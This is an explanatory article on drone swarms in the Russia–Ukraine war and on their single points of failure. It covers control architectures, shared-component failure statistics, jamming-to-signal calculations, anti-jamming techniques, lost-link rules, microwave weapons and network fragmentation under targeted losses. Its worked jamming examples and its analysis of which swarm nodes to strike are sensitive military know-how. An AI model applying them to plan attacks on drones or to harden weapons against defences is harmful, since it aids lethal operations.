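# Single points of failure in drone swarms: jamming, corrupted signals and shared faults

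## What is a drone swarm, and what does it depend on?

A drone is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody on board, steered remotely by a person, by its own software, or by both. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate and adjust to one another. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a swarm as anything from three to thousands of drones that cooperate "with limited need for human attention and control". Armed forces want swarms because one person could direct many vehicles, and because a defender with a limited stock of interceptors struggles to stop dozens of cheap attackers at once. Civilian uses include searching for missing people and tracking wildfires.

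Specialists agree less on what counts as coordination. Haider and Schmidt (2022), in *Defining the Swarm*, explained that NATO's specialists had trouble settling on a definition because developers care how autonomous the drones are, while air defenders care how many are coming and how they move. The two officers therefore proposed to define a swarm by its observable behaviour, as multiple entities in formation that show coordinated behaviour towards an objective, regardless of what produces it. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) instead defines a swarm by the process that produces the behaviour. Working out what can go wrong requires knowing that process, because two formations may look identical from the ground even though only one relies on a control station and stops when the station loses power.

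Artem Veselov distinguishes swarms from salvos in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). A hundred drones launched together along pre-programmed routes are a large salvo, while a hundred that exchange information and redistribute targets after losses are close to a real swarm. Drones that follow synchronised plans without communicating fall in between, since their coordination is all planned in advance. Drone light shows are closer to a salvo than a swarm because every movement is fixed before take-off.

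Most of what people now call swarming is single-operator, multi-platform control, in which one person directs many drones through software and the drones make few or no decisions as a group. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argued in July 2026 that this is the best description of current technology. His RUSI commentary, *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, also points out that some popular visions of Chinese drone clouds are based on light shows that are "entirely pre-programmed".

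### Practice in 2026

Collectively intelligent swarms have appeared in live-fire trials, but according to the RUSI commentary nobody has used them on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. Ukrainian officials gave a similar account in May. *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality*, an AFP report published by Kyiv Post, quotes deputy commander-in-chief Andrii Lebedenko as saying of the country's projects that "they're not large-scale, but they're growing".

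The closest thing to an exception is the software of Swarmer, a Ukrainian-US company that has supplied combat units since April 2024. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night operation with three drones. The company says its drones can decide the order of attack among themselves and adapt when one runs low on battery. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor describes a common set-up of one reconnaissance drone and two strike drones, with a crew of three where the same job used to take nine. It also reports that the company's technology has been used in more than 100,000 missions. That seems to conflict with "no meaningful scale", but the small size of the groups explains much of the difference. Militarnyi puts current combat deployments at three, eight or perhaps twenty-five systems at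 a time, and a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI notes that most cheap drones still have an operator each.

Russia launches drones in large numbers, but there is little sign that they coordinate with each other. It sent almost 1,000 against Ukraine in a record raid in March 2026, and the military expert quoted in UNN's *Is there a threat of FPV drone strikes on rear cities* declined to call even that a swarm. But another Ukrainian expert, Anatolii Khrapchynskyi, said in RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026) that Russian drones now change their routes in flight over a mesh network, in which drones pass on messages for each other so that traffic can take several paths. Both experts could be right, because a drone can receive a new route through a chain of relays while a person on the ground makes all the decisions. Militarnyi accepts that some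 Russian decoys may serve as relays, but finds no public evidence of hundreds of drones reassigning targets among themselves.

One-operator control, by contrast, is growing fast. A 2007 study predicted that one person could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School ran 50 from a single ground station in 2015, and the RUSI commentary puts today's figure at 100. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, has one operator control a whole raid to save manpower. In November 2026 the US Department of War said it had advanced its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software for directing a mixed fleet of air, sea and ground drones. In the announcement, carried by Newsroom America as *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), a Navy SEAL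 on the programme said that it "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". Although meant as praise, this also describes a fleet controlled through one person and one piece of software.

### One mission, from launch to return

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes the steps of a cargo run by the "Da Vinci Wolves" battalion. An *operator* marks an area on a map, and software then calculates routes for the whole group so that the drones do not collide. Those routes are the *mission plan*, and a mistake in it, such as a wrong delivery point, is sent to every drone at once.

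The *shared software* consists of the planning program, the control screen and the code on the drones. Small computers on board turn each command into changes of motor speed. Drones with different airframes can run the same software. Swarmer's product, for example, fits many kinds of drone. Its chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that this variety helps in battle because a known type of drone is easier for an enemy to bring down. The variety would not protect the drones from a bug in their shared code.

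Most drones rely on *satellite navigation* such as GPS to find their way, and small aircraft often use it even to hover on the spot. Submerged drones cannot receive the signal well, so researchers have tried surface buoys that pick up GPS and exchange sound signals with the vehicles below, which then depend on the buoy as well. The Ukrainian cargo drones fly without GPS, and the ministry therefore calls them "invulnerable" to electronic warfare. But in the same announcement it credits "secure communications" with keeping them oriented. If that is right, the group depends on radio instead of satellites.

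*Onboard sensors* such as cameras and laser rangefinders can take over part of the navigation, and they let a drone avoid obstacles or recognise a landing place. Each drone carries its own sensors, but all the drones usually run the same image-recognition model, so fog or an unfamiliar landscape may cause the same errors across the whole group.

A *command link* carries orders to the drones and returns video and status throughout the flight. All the cargo drones connect to one interface. The operator switches between them with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes, so the link matters most when the drones are likely to be far away and close to the enemy. According to the RUSI commentary, high-definition video can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, so units put relays in the air or on the ground. Longer flights may need a satellite service such as Starlink, whose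 outages have interrupted Ukrainian operations.

*Inter-drone links* carry positions, observations and plans between drones. A group flying planned routes needs little of this traffic, while a group that divides up targets in flight needs a lot. According to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, early Swarmer missions overloaded their networks even without enemy interference.

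If the link holds, the drones then return. If it drops, each drone follows its lost-link behaviour, a rule its designers chose beforehand, which may be to hover, return, land or carry on. This rule is part of the shared software too, so a bad choice affects every drone that loses contact. The ministry reports that the battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of adopting the system. That result covers only one unit and comes from the institution promoting the technology, but it explains why commanders accept the dependencies.

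### Three ways to control a group

Where decisions are made determines how much each dependency matters. Under centralised control, a single ground station or leader drone makes all the decisions. *Sustainable Air-Ground Integrated Coverage Networks* (2026) lists the drawbacks as a single point of failure and poor performance as numbers grow. Hierarchical control splits the group into clusters whose leaders direct the followers. Losing a leader may then leave only its own cluster without direction, but *sVIRGO* (2026) notes that leaders fixed before launch remain single points of failure and obvious targets. Newer designs let the group reorganise itself in flight. Under decentralised control, each drone acts on its own observations and on messages from its neighbours, so no single drone is essential. However, *LAEI* (2026) notes that local decisions may drift away from the overall mission.

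Real systems mix central and decentralised control. The Hoover Institution suggests having one expensive drone direct many cheap ones. Forces could field this arrangement sooner than a fully communicating swarm, but it depends heavily on the expensive drone. *Facultative Swarming* (2026) proposes central control as the normal state, with a switch to decentralised control when bandwidth runs short, the command channel is attacked, or the operator is lost. The switching logic then has to work on every drone under those conditions.

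### Losing ten drones, or all of them

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system, such as the only ground station in a centrally controlled group. In a common-mode failure, many units fail together from one shared cause, even though each has its own copy of the part that fails. For example, a hundred drones may each carry a navigation receiver, but all the receivers go wrong together if the satellite signal does.

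Suppose each of 100 drones has a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent. The average loss is 100 × 0.1 = 10 drones. The standard deviation, which measures how much results vary around the average, is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3, so a commander can plan for the losses by sending a few extra drones. Now suppose the drones never fail individually but all rely on one component, which has the same 10% chance of failing. The average loss is still 10, but each mission has a 90% chance of losing no drones and a 10% chance of losing all 100.

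| 100 drones, 10% chance of failure | Independent failures | One shared component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average loss | 10 drones | 10 drones |
| Standard deviation | 3 drones | 30 drones |
| Chance of losing none | about 1 in 38,000 | 9 in 10 |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | less than 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Chance of losing all 100 | practically zero | 1 in 10 |

If the job needs 80 working drones, the independent fleet falls short less than once in a thousand missions and the dependent fleet once in ten. Sending more drones makes the independent fleet's losses much steadier in proportion to its size, but it doesn't reduce the dependent fleet's risk. A thousand independent drones would lose about 100, give or take 9 or 10, while a thousand drones that share one component would still all fail together in one mission out of ten.

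Actual fleets lie somewhere between the two columns, and even a small shared risk matters. If each drone has a 9% risk of its own and the whole fleet shares a 1% risk, any one drone is about as reliable as before, but the whole fleet is now lost in one mission in a hundred. Armies and manufacturers like to quote an average loss rate, but that rate is about the same in all these fleets, however much of the risk is shared.

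### Does coordination protect a group or expose it?

Some argue that numbers and dispersal make swarms resilient. GAO lists the ability to keep operating when individual drones drop out among their advantages. Kupriienko goes further, defining a true swarm as one with no leader and no single point of failure, in which every member has full information about the others and can decide independently, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor. Kupriienko sells swarm software, and a definition is not evidence that a product meets it. Still, the engineering idea is sound within limits, because if any drone can do any other's job, losing one only reduces the size of the group by one.

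Zachary Kallenborn, a US researcher on drone warfare, argues that a swarm gives an enemy more to jam than a single drone does. A single drone usually needs a signal from its operator, while drones in a swarm also need signals from each other. If communication inside the group breaks, Kallenborn (2022) told a US Army War College interviewer in *InfoSwarms*, "the notion of a swarm stops being meaningful". The software that assigns tasks is another target for hackers, and most swarms at the time relied heavily on GPS. Autonomy helps only partly, because it moves some of the weakness elsewhere. A drone that needs fewer orders is harder to jam, but it needs more complex computing and perhaps more satellite navigation, Kallenborn wrote in Modern War Institute's *From Electronic Warfare to Cyber and Beyond*.

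Kallenborn reasoned from open sources, without tests, and left open how jamming would affect a real swarm, since one with a dedicated leader might respond very differently from a fully decentralised one. According to European Security & Defence's *Countering the Swarm* (2022), drones that lose GPS can use each other to work out where they are, but the radio traffic this requires gives a defender early warning and something to attack.

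Much of the dispute is about what the drones can still do once coordination fails. If they can continue as a hundred separate aircraft with usable routes, an attack on their links removes the abilities that swarming added, but having many drones still helps. If they cannot navigate or finish the job without those links, coordination has moved the fleet from the left-hand column of the table towards the right.

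## How does jamming cut drones off from their operators and from each other?

A jammer disrupts the links between drones and their operators, and among the drones themselves, by transmitting radio energy on the frequencies they use. The sender's transmitter still works, but its signal reaches the receiver mixed with a stronger one. A digital receiver identifies which of a few known patterns was sent, thousands of times a second or more, and interference makes it get some of them wrong. Error-correcting codes can repair a limited number of these errors in each message, so the operator may notice nothing at first. When there are too many errors to repair, the receiver discards whole messages, the video freezes and orders stop getting through.

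What matters is how strong the jamming is compared with the wanted signal when both reach the same receiver. Engineers call this the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S. In free space, with no ground or obstacles in the way, a signal spreads over the surface of an ever larger sphere, so twice the distance leaves a quarter of the power. If the jammer and the sender have equal antennas, the other terms cancel and the ratio is:

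J/S = (jammer power / sender power) × (sender distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the receiver. Engineers usually give the ratio in decibels (dB) because it can vary from millionths to millions. A ratio R equals 10 × log₁₀(R) dB, so 0 dB means that the jamming and the signal are equally strong, +10 dB means that the jamming is ten times stronger, and −10 dB means that it is ten times weaker. Multiplying ratios means adding their decibel values, so it is easy to see how much each defence contributes.

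Suppose a drone is 5 km from an operator with a 1 W transmitter and 10 km from a 10 W jammer. The jammer has ten times the power, but its signal weakens by an extra factor of four because it is twice as far away. The jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is therefore (10/1) × (5/10)² = 2.5, or about +4 dB, and an unprotected link fails. If the same drone also receives a 0.1 W signal from a neighbour 100 m away, J/S for that link is (10/0.1) × (0.1/10)² = 0.01, or −20 dB. The neighbour's signal is a hundred times stronger than the jamming, so that link holds.

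| Who is sending to the drone | Sender's distance | 10 W jammer's distance | J/S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator, 1 W | 5 km | 10 km | 2.5 (+4 dB) |
| Neighbour, 0.1 W | 100 m | 10 km | 0.01 (−20 dB) |
| Neighbour, 0.1 W | 1 km | 10 km | 1 (0 dB) |
| Neighbour, 0.1 W | 100 m | 1 km | 1 (0 dB) |

The long link to the operator therefore tends to break first. This qualifies Kallenborn's point about the extra links in a swarm, because a jammer that has cut off the operator may still be far too weak to stop drones a hundred metres apart from exchanging positions. This advantage shrinks if the drones spread out, and a widely spaced swarm may split into groups that cannot communicate with each other. It also shrinks as the drones approach the jammer. Drones attacking a defended target usually fly towards its jammers, so they are likely to lose contact with the operator on the way in and with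 each other near the end.

The drone receives the orders and the operator receives the video, often on different frequencies. If the jammer in the example is beyond the drone on the same line, it is 15 km from the operator. The J/S for a 1 W video signal from the drone is then 10 × (5/15)² = 1.1, or about +0.5 dB, which is slightly better than for the orders. Jamming can therefore block either the orders or the video while the other still gets through.

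Whether a link survives jamming depends as much on how much data it must carry as on the geometry, and video needs far more data than orders do. Lourenço and Grilo (2025), in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior*, calculate a link's capacity from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, C = B × log₂(1 + SINR). C is the highest possible data rate, B is the bandwidth, and SINR is the strength of the wanted signal divided by that of interference and noise together. If the jamming acts like noise and swamps all other noise, SINR is the inverse of J/S. With their bandwidth of 20 MHz, the operator's link in the example could carry at most 20 × log₂(1.4), or about 10 megabits per second, and the neighbour's link about 133. A radio set to send 20 megabits per second of video could not use the operator's link, but one that sends short orders very slowly and redundantly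 could.

### Hills, trees and real antennas

Near the ground, signals usually fade faster than the square of the distance. Lourenço and Grilo use an exponent of 2.7 instead of 2. With that exponent, the figures for the two links in the example change from +4 dB to about +2 dB and from −20 dB to about −34 dB. Faster fading favours the closer transmitter, so it helps neighbouring drones most.

Obstacles can matter more than distance. If the jammer's signal at the drone is 4 dB stronger than the operator's, a ridge that weakens the operator's signal by 20 dB increases that advantage to 24 dB. The same ridge between the drone and the jammer would instead leave the jammer's signal 16 dB weaker than the operator's. In Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based on 38 interviews, one participant describes how units map the jamming, find corridors through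 it and use the ground as a shield. But a drone that descends towards a target may drop behind a hill or a building and lose the operator's signal even without jamming.

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026) calls reliable communication the central constraint on ground drones in Ukraine. Most of these drones still rely on manual or semi-autonomous control within line of sight. Satellite terminals extend the range but can lose the connection under trees.

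Real antennas also differ. An operator who replaces an antenna that radiates in all directions with one that concentrates its power tenfold towards the drone gains 10 dB, enough to turn +4 dB into −6 dB. The defender can improve the jammer's antenna in the same way. A small drone's antenna also receives better from some directions than from others, so a sharp turn may weaken the operator's signal just as the jamming gets stronger. The formula is useful for comparing links and estimating the effect of a change in power or distance, but it cannot predict exactly where a particular drone will lose its link.

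### Protecting the signal

*Spread spectrum* trades data rate for resistance to jamming. The sender multiplies each bit of data by a fast code, which spreads the signal over a much wider band than the data needs. A receiver with the same code can gather the signal back together, while the jamming, which does not match the code, stays spread out. If the code has 100 steps for each bit, the signal gains a factor of 100, or 20 dB, over the jamming, and the jamming-to-signal ratio on the operator's link in the example falls from +4 dB to −16 dB. But the band now carries only a hundredth of the data it could have carried, which is enough for steering commands but not for good video. A jammer with 100 times the power, or the same jammer at a tenth of the distance, cancels the gain.

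In *frequency hopping*, the sender and receiver change channels together on a schedule that the jammer does not know. A jammer that stays on one of 100 channels spoils about one hop in 100, which error correction can repair. If it covers all 100 at once, each channel gets only a hundredth of its power. A Ukrainian developer whom Molloy interviewed said that drones now leave a jammed frequency automatically and may hop across hundreds.

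Drone control in Ukraine relied mainly on two frequency bands in 2023, but by 2025 it ranged from about 300 to 1,200 MHz. Molloy reports that jammers along the front cannot cover all of it. Jammer manufacturers responded by raising power. A 20 W module could be effective in 2022–2023, but by 2026 anything below roughly 50 W per channel was often not worthwhile. By the formula, that increase adds only 4 dB and lengthens the jammer's reach by about 60%, and it requires much larger batteries. A smaller part of the industry now builds jammers that detect which channels are in use and concentrate on those, which makes frequency hopping less effective.

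Frequency hopping is also harder inside a swarm because the drones must avoid interfering with each other. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes how signals from many neighbours add up at each receiver, making it hard for a drone to tell this interference from hostile jamming. A drone that confuses the two may raise its power or change channel and make communication worse for the others. The survey also notes that fast-moving drones face constantly changing radio conditions and have little spare capacity for equipment or computing, so a defence that works on a vehicle or a mast may not suit a drone.

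*Directional antennas* help by receiving mainly from the sender's direction. They suit a link with a fixed operator better than a swarm, where a drone may have neighbours on every side. *Null-steering antennas* combine the signals from several antenna elements to create a null, a direction from which incoming signals cancel out, and the drone points this null at the jammer. An antenna with more elements can usually block more directions, but it is larger and more expensive.

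Larger attack drones already use this principle to protect satellite navigation. According to Molloy, Russia's Shahed-type drones often had antennas with four to six channels in 2023, and most now have at least 12. Kostiuk and colleagues write that such antennas have made ordinary broadband jamming of satellite navigation largely ineffective against modernised Russian equipment, which has pushed Ukraine towards using false signals instead. Because satellites are always overhead, the antenna can safely block signals from the side. But when a drone needs to receive signals from moving neighbours, a neighbour and the jammer may be in the same direction, and the null then blocks both signals.

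### Four simulated drones and one jammer

Lourenço and Grilo tested whether a swarm could manage this by moving its drones as well as its antennas. They simulated four drones crossing a two-dimensional area while a stationary jammer transmitted from a known position. Software planned the flight in rounds of 13.4 seconds. It scored each formation on both the average capacity of its links and the capacity of the weakest one, so a formation could not score well if it left one drone poorly connected.

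The first tests compared different antenna directions in four fixed formations. Directions chosen by a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates candidate solutions and keeps the best, scored at least twice as high as pointing every null at the jammer. This is probably because the best direction must also avoid blocking signals from the other drones. The later tests still pointed every null at the jammer and optimised only the drones' positions, to save computing time.

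They then compared the genetic algorithm with models trained to copy its answers, and with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. These are the results when the drones had to avoid each other throughout the flight:

| Method | Average link | Weakest link | Collision rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic algorithm | 5.9 kbit/s | 2.6 kbit/s | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.9 kbit/s | 1.2 kbit/s | 0% |
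| Copying the nearest known answer | 3.2 kbit/s | 1.3 kbit/s | 25% |
| Copying with a random forest | 0.4 kbit/s | 0.2 kbit/s | 95% |
| Random positions | 0.9 kbit/s | 0.2 kbit/s | 86% |

Good positioning made the average link about six or seven times faster than random positions did. Reinforcement learning's average link speed was fairly close to the genetic algorithm's, but its weakest link was less than half as fast. Once trained, it also ran much more quickly than the genetic algorithm. A few kilobits per second can carry short position reports but no useful video. When the simulation allowed collisions, reinforcement learning reached an average of 21 megabits per second, more than 4,000 times its collision-free result. Much of that gain probably came from drones crowding together in ways that real aircraft could not.

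The absolute speeds are a poor guide to real swarms, because the simulated jammer had a power of 10 megawatts. That is 100,000 times the 100 W per channel that Molloy's interviewee called "very powerful", so real links should do much better. In other respects the test was easy, because there was only one jammer, it never moved, and the software had its position. The software also planned for all four drones together, and the two researchers leave decentralised control for future work. On a real mission, such a planner would have to send its instructions over the same links it was meant to protect.

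### When the link drops

If a drone receives no valid signal for a set time, its autopilot switches to its lost-link behaviour. With a short wait, a brief burst of jamming can abort the mission, but a longer wait leaves the drone flying unsupervised for longer.

*Hovering* suits a short interruption, because the operator may regain control while the job is still possible. But a hovering drone drains its battery and is an easy target, and staying in place does not weaken the jamming. The enemy may also be jamming the satellite navigation that the drone uses to hold its position. A fixed-wing drone has to circle instead.

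*Returning* may save the drone and often takes it out of the jammed area, so the link can recover. But the defender has then protected the target without shooting anything down. The drone must also be able to find its way home, and anyone who follows it may find the crew. That is a serious risk in Ukraine, where Molloy describes the operator as "Target #1".

*Landing* stops a drone from wandering and makes sense for a light aircraft over open ground. Over a crowd, it may hurt someone, and near the front, the enemy may capture a working drone. The equivalent for boats and ground vehicles is to stop. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainian units typically have two or three ground robots for every 30 soldiers and cannot risk one to rescue another, so a vehicle that stops in the wrong place may be lost permanently.

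Drones that *carry on* when jammed can still complete their missions. One of Molloy's interviewees described drones that fly by airspeed and compass and continue without external signals. Another explained that a drone whose pilot has already locked its camera on to a target can finish the approach without video, provided the target does not move. But nobody can redirect the drone or call it off, even if civilians or friendly troops have moved into its path. Without a position reference, wind will also push it further off course the longer it flies.

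These choices are harder for a group because a jammer that covers the whole formation can trigger the same rule in every drone within seconds. If they all return at once along the shortest route, they may collide or arrive together at a landing site meant for one at a time, a problem that testing drones individually will not reveal. Designers can reduce that risk by assigning different heights and waiting times. They can also change the rule during the mission, for example so that drones return if the link fails on the way out but continue if it fails in the last few hundred metres.

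### Losses in Ukraine

*Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 RUSI report by Watling and Reynolds, found that 60–80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones missed their targets. These are small aircraft that a pilot wearing video goggles usually steers straight into the target. Jamming is only one of several causes of the misses, so the figure doesn't measure losses from jamming alone. The two researchers had visited five brigades and some assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and RUSI calls their report "a series of field notes", not an academic study.

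They also found that radio-controlled drones are hard to use in large numbers, which fits the interference that Yang and colleagues describe. If drones share a crowded band, a twentieth drone may interfere with the other nineteen. A commander who launches three times as many drones at once to make up for a 70% miss rate may therefore not get three times as many hits.

A 2023 estimate that Ukraine was losing 10,000 drones a month still circulates. It doesn't reflect the current rate, since by Molloy's count Ukraine used more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025. At that scale, drones can be highly effective despite high losses. Molloy also credits small drones with 60–70% of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed.

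Most figures from 2026 do not measure the effect of jamming on its own. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports a RUSI estimate for Ukraine's attack drones, but it covers air defence and gives no separate share for jamming. Radio control remains common. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) says that 32% of Ukrainian and 24% of Russian drones fly on fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and that would leave most of them on radio. The Kyiv Independent, however, describes Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia.

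Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* gives a figure for Russian long-range drones lost to electronic warfare (EW), the military term for jamming and other attacks on signals. The figure comes from an Institute for the Study of War assessment, apparently from late 2024, that covers two months. Not every “lost” drone was necessarily lost to electronic warfare, because a drone that disappears without being shot down may have broken down or run out of fuel. The figure is also out of date. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine's rear defences moved from electronic warfare towards physically hitting the drones as Russia fitted better antennas. Molloy reports that cheap interceptor drones now bring down one in three of the Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine.

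Kostiuk and colleagues write that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur artillery shells, which steer by satellite navigation, from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. A shell has no pilot to make mistakes and no video link to lose, so this drop is easier to attribute to jamming than a drone's miss. It also shows how one form of interference can make nearly a whole stock of identical weapons inaccurate, although these shells rely on satellite signals rather than the command link that a first-person-view drone uses.

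Public footage is a poor guide to how often jamming succeeds. The Australian Army Research Centre warns of a "visibility bias", in which people judge how well a weapon generally works from exceptional cases on video. People are more likely to share a clip of a hit than the few seconds of static from a drone that lost its signal.

Molloy describes jammers cutting off their own side's drones and radios, as do Kostiuk and colleagues, who say that avoiding this often takes coordination down to the platoon. Ukraine has many jammers from many manufacturers, scattered across vehicles and positions, and is only now building a common map of which ones are active. A drone unit may therefore lose its whole group of drones when a neighbouring unit switches on a jammer. A powerful jammer also reveals its own position. One interviewee told Molloy that units often send a drone to destroy the jamming station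 first and let the others follow.

### Weapons that attack the electronics

A jammer needs a radio link to attack, and it doesn't damage the drone. High-power radio weapons, which often use microwaves, send out pulses strong enough to drive unwanted currents through a drone's wiring and circuits, so that the flight computer resets or a component burns out. CSDS (2026), a research centre at the Free University of Brussels (VUB), treats jamming and "frying" a drone's electronics as separate techniques. Frying can also stop drones that are controlled by cable or navigate for themselves, because it attacks the electronics directly.

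Such weapons appeal to defenders because one pulse can hit several drones across a wide arc, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* explains. Their range is limited because they must deliver enough energy to disrupt a drone's circuits, whereas a jammer only has to overpower a faint signal. The power reaching the drone also falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

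In April 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence announced that British soldiers had used a radio-wave weapon to bring down two drone swarms in a single engagement at a test range in west Wales, and more than 100 drones across all the trials. It said the weapon could reach up to 1 km and cost about 10 pence a shot. The trial is good evidence that the weapon works on several drones at once. But the weapon was a demonstrator, the ministry was reporting on its own programme, and a test range is easier than a battlefield where drones arrive from several directions and the weapon itself is a target.

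Inside Unmanned Systems reported that no laser or microwave weapon had entered regular US service, and Molloy's study, which covers events up to June 2026, describes current microwave systems as prototypes or under test, with limited range and power. One interviewee thought reflective materials would make them easy to counter but would also make the drone more visible to radar. Others worried about damage to friendly equipment nearby. Shielding a drone against microwaves adds weight and expense, which is a problem if the drone is useful mainly because it is cheap. A manufacturer that leaves shielding out of one drone usually leaves it out of the whole production run, so a pulse strong enough to stop one will probably stop every other drone of that model at the same distance.

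## Does a swarm with no central controller survive the loss of drones and links?

A swarm with no central controller can usually survive the loss of some drones, but how many depends on which ones are lost and how the rest are linked. Engineers model the swarm as a network, with a point for each drone and a line between any two drones that can exchange messages directly. A partition occurs when losses split the network into groups that cannot reach each other, even through relays.

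A network's *connectivity* is the smallest number of drones whose loss splits the rest. Losing a single drone can split a network with connectivity 1, while a network with connectivity 3 stays connected after any two losses because at least three separate routes link every pair of drones.

Ten drones could be linked in a star, a chain or a ring. In a *star*, nine drones exchange messages only with the tenth, the hub. In a *chain*, each drone exchanges messages with the one in front and the one behind. A *ring* is a chain whose two ends are also linked.

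| Ten drones | Star | Chain | Ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Connectivity | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance that one random loss splits the rest | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| Chance that two random losses split the rest | 20% | 93% | 78% |
| Largest group after the worst single loss | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Largest group after the worst two losses | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Average largest group after two random losses | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.2 |

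Losing the hub of the star isolates all nine other drones, while losing any other drone leaves the rest connected. The chain breaks if it loses any of the eight drones between its ends. The ring survives the loss of any one drone because messages can go round the other way, but losing two drones splits it unless they were next to each other.

Jamming often removes links but leaves the drones flying. Losing one link cuts one drone off from the star and splits the chain in two. The ring stays connected but becomes a chain, so the next loss will probably split it.

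The last row of the table shows that after two random losses, the star keeps a slightly larger group together than the ring does, even though the star has lower connectivity. Connectivity describes the worst case, so it matters most when an enemy can find the hub. If the only danger is random breakdowns, the star is a reasonable choice.

Higher connectivity requires more links. For a connectivity of 3, each of the ten drones needs at least three neighbours, so the swarm needs at least 10 × 3 / 2 = 15 links. Linking every drone directly to every other would take 45.

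### Random losses and chosen losses

Albert, Jeong and Barabási published the best-known result on this difference in 2000, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*. They removed points from two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In one kind, most points had roughly the same number of links, while in the other, a few hubs had many links and most points had only a few.

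When the three physicists removed 5% of the points at random, the average route through the hub network stayed the same length, because most of the points removed had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled the average route. The hub network fell apart after losing about 18% of its best-connected points. The more even network fell apart after losing about 28% of its points, and it made little difference whether those were chosen or removed at random.

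Most drone swarms don't look like the hub network, because each drone's radio reaches only nearby drones. Norrenbrock, Melchert and Hartmann studied networks closer to a swarm in *Fragmentation properties of two-dimensional Proximity Graphs considering random failures and targeted attacks* (2015). In one type, they scattered points at random over a square and linked every pair within a certain distance, choosing the shortest distance that connected the whole network. By their formula, each of the N points then has about ln(15.7 × N) neighbours on average, which is about 7 for 100 drones and 10 for 1,000.

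Even with seven neighbours per drone on average, such a network depends on a single link. Its longest link must be the only connection between two parts of the group, since otherwise a slightly shorter range would have been enough to connect them. A drone at one end of that link may have few neighbours and still carry all the traffic between the two parts, so an enemy who counts neighbours could overlook it. A better measure of a drone's importance is *betweenness*, the number of shortest routes between other drones that pass through it.

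*Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) explains that bottlenecks arise when a network has few links or when geography limits which points can connect. *Vulnerable Connectivity Caused by Local Communities in Spatial Networks* (2024) tested networks of 1,024 points without large hubs by repeatedly removing the point with the highest betweenness. Networks with evenly spread points held together better than those with points concentrated in certain areas. A swarm that gathers around two targets, with only a few drones in between, is therefore probably easier to split than one spread evenly over the same ground.

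A swarm may also lose drones or links all in one place, for example when a jammer covers part of the formation. *Robustness of Interdependent Random Geometric Networks* (2017) found that very large networks can keep a large connected part after losing every point in a limited area, if they were dense enough beforehand. This is little reassurance for the groups of three to twenty-five drones that fly in Ukraine today, because a whole group might fit inside the affected area.

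An attacker needs information to choose the right target. *From Static to Adaptive Defense* (2025), a simulation study of attacks on swarm communications, includes an attacker who strikes where the disruption is likely to be greatest but needs time for reconnaissance before each attack. If the swarm changes its routes during the reconnaissance, the attacker may hit a drone that no longer matters much.

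### How relays and leaders become critical

A drone can become critical without anyone giving it a special role. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a mixed swarm of aircraft and boats in *Criticality-Based Dynamic Topology Optimization for Enhancing Aerial-Marine Swarm Resilience*. In their model, a message crosses a link with probability exp(−(d/d₀)ⁿ), where d is the distance, d₀ is a reference distance, and n is 2 in free space and higher in cluttered surroundings.

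If two drones in free space are exactly d₀ apart, a direct message gets through 37% of the time. A relay halfway between them raises this to exp(−2 × 0.5²), or 61%, so the best route goes through the relay. If several pairs of drones have the same drone between them, they all depend on it.

Long chains of relays are especially fragile. If an order has to pass through eight drones and each has a 95% chance of still working, the chance that all eight do is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

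The Russian drones that relay messages for each other may already form such chains. In 24 Канал's *Дрони обмінюються сигналами між собою* (2026), the Ukrainian air force spokesman Yurii Ihnat says that Russian drones often fly one behind another along the border with Belarus. If each can reach only the next, shooting down one in the middle cuts off those beyond it. A drone with a longer-range radio could reach past the gap. *Chinese-made mesh modems are giving Russian drones longer-range control over Ukraine* (Cawley, 2026) describes equipment that extends the range of control, but operators may respond by spacing the drones further apart.

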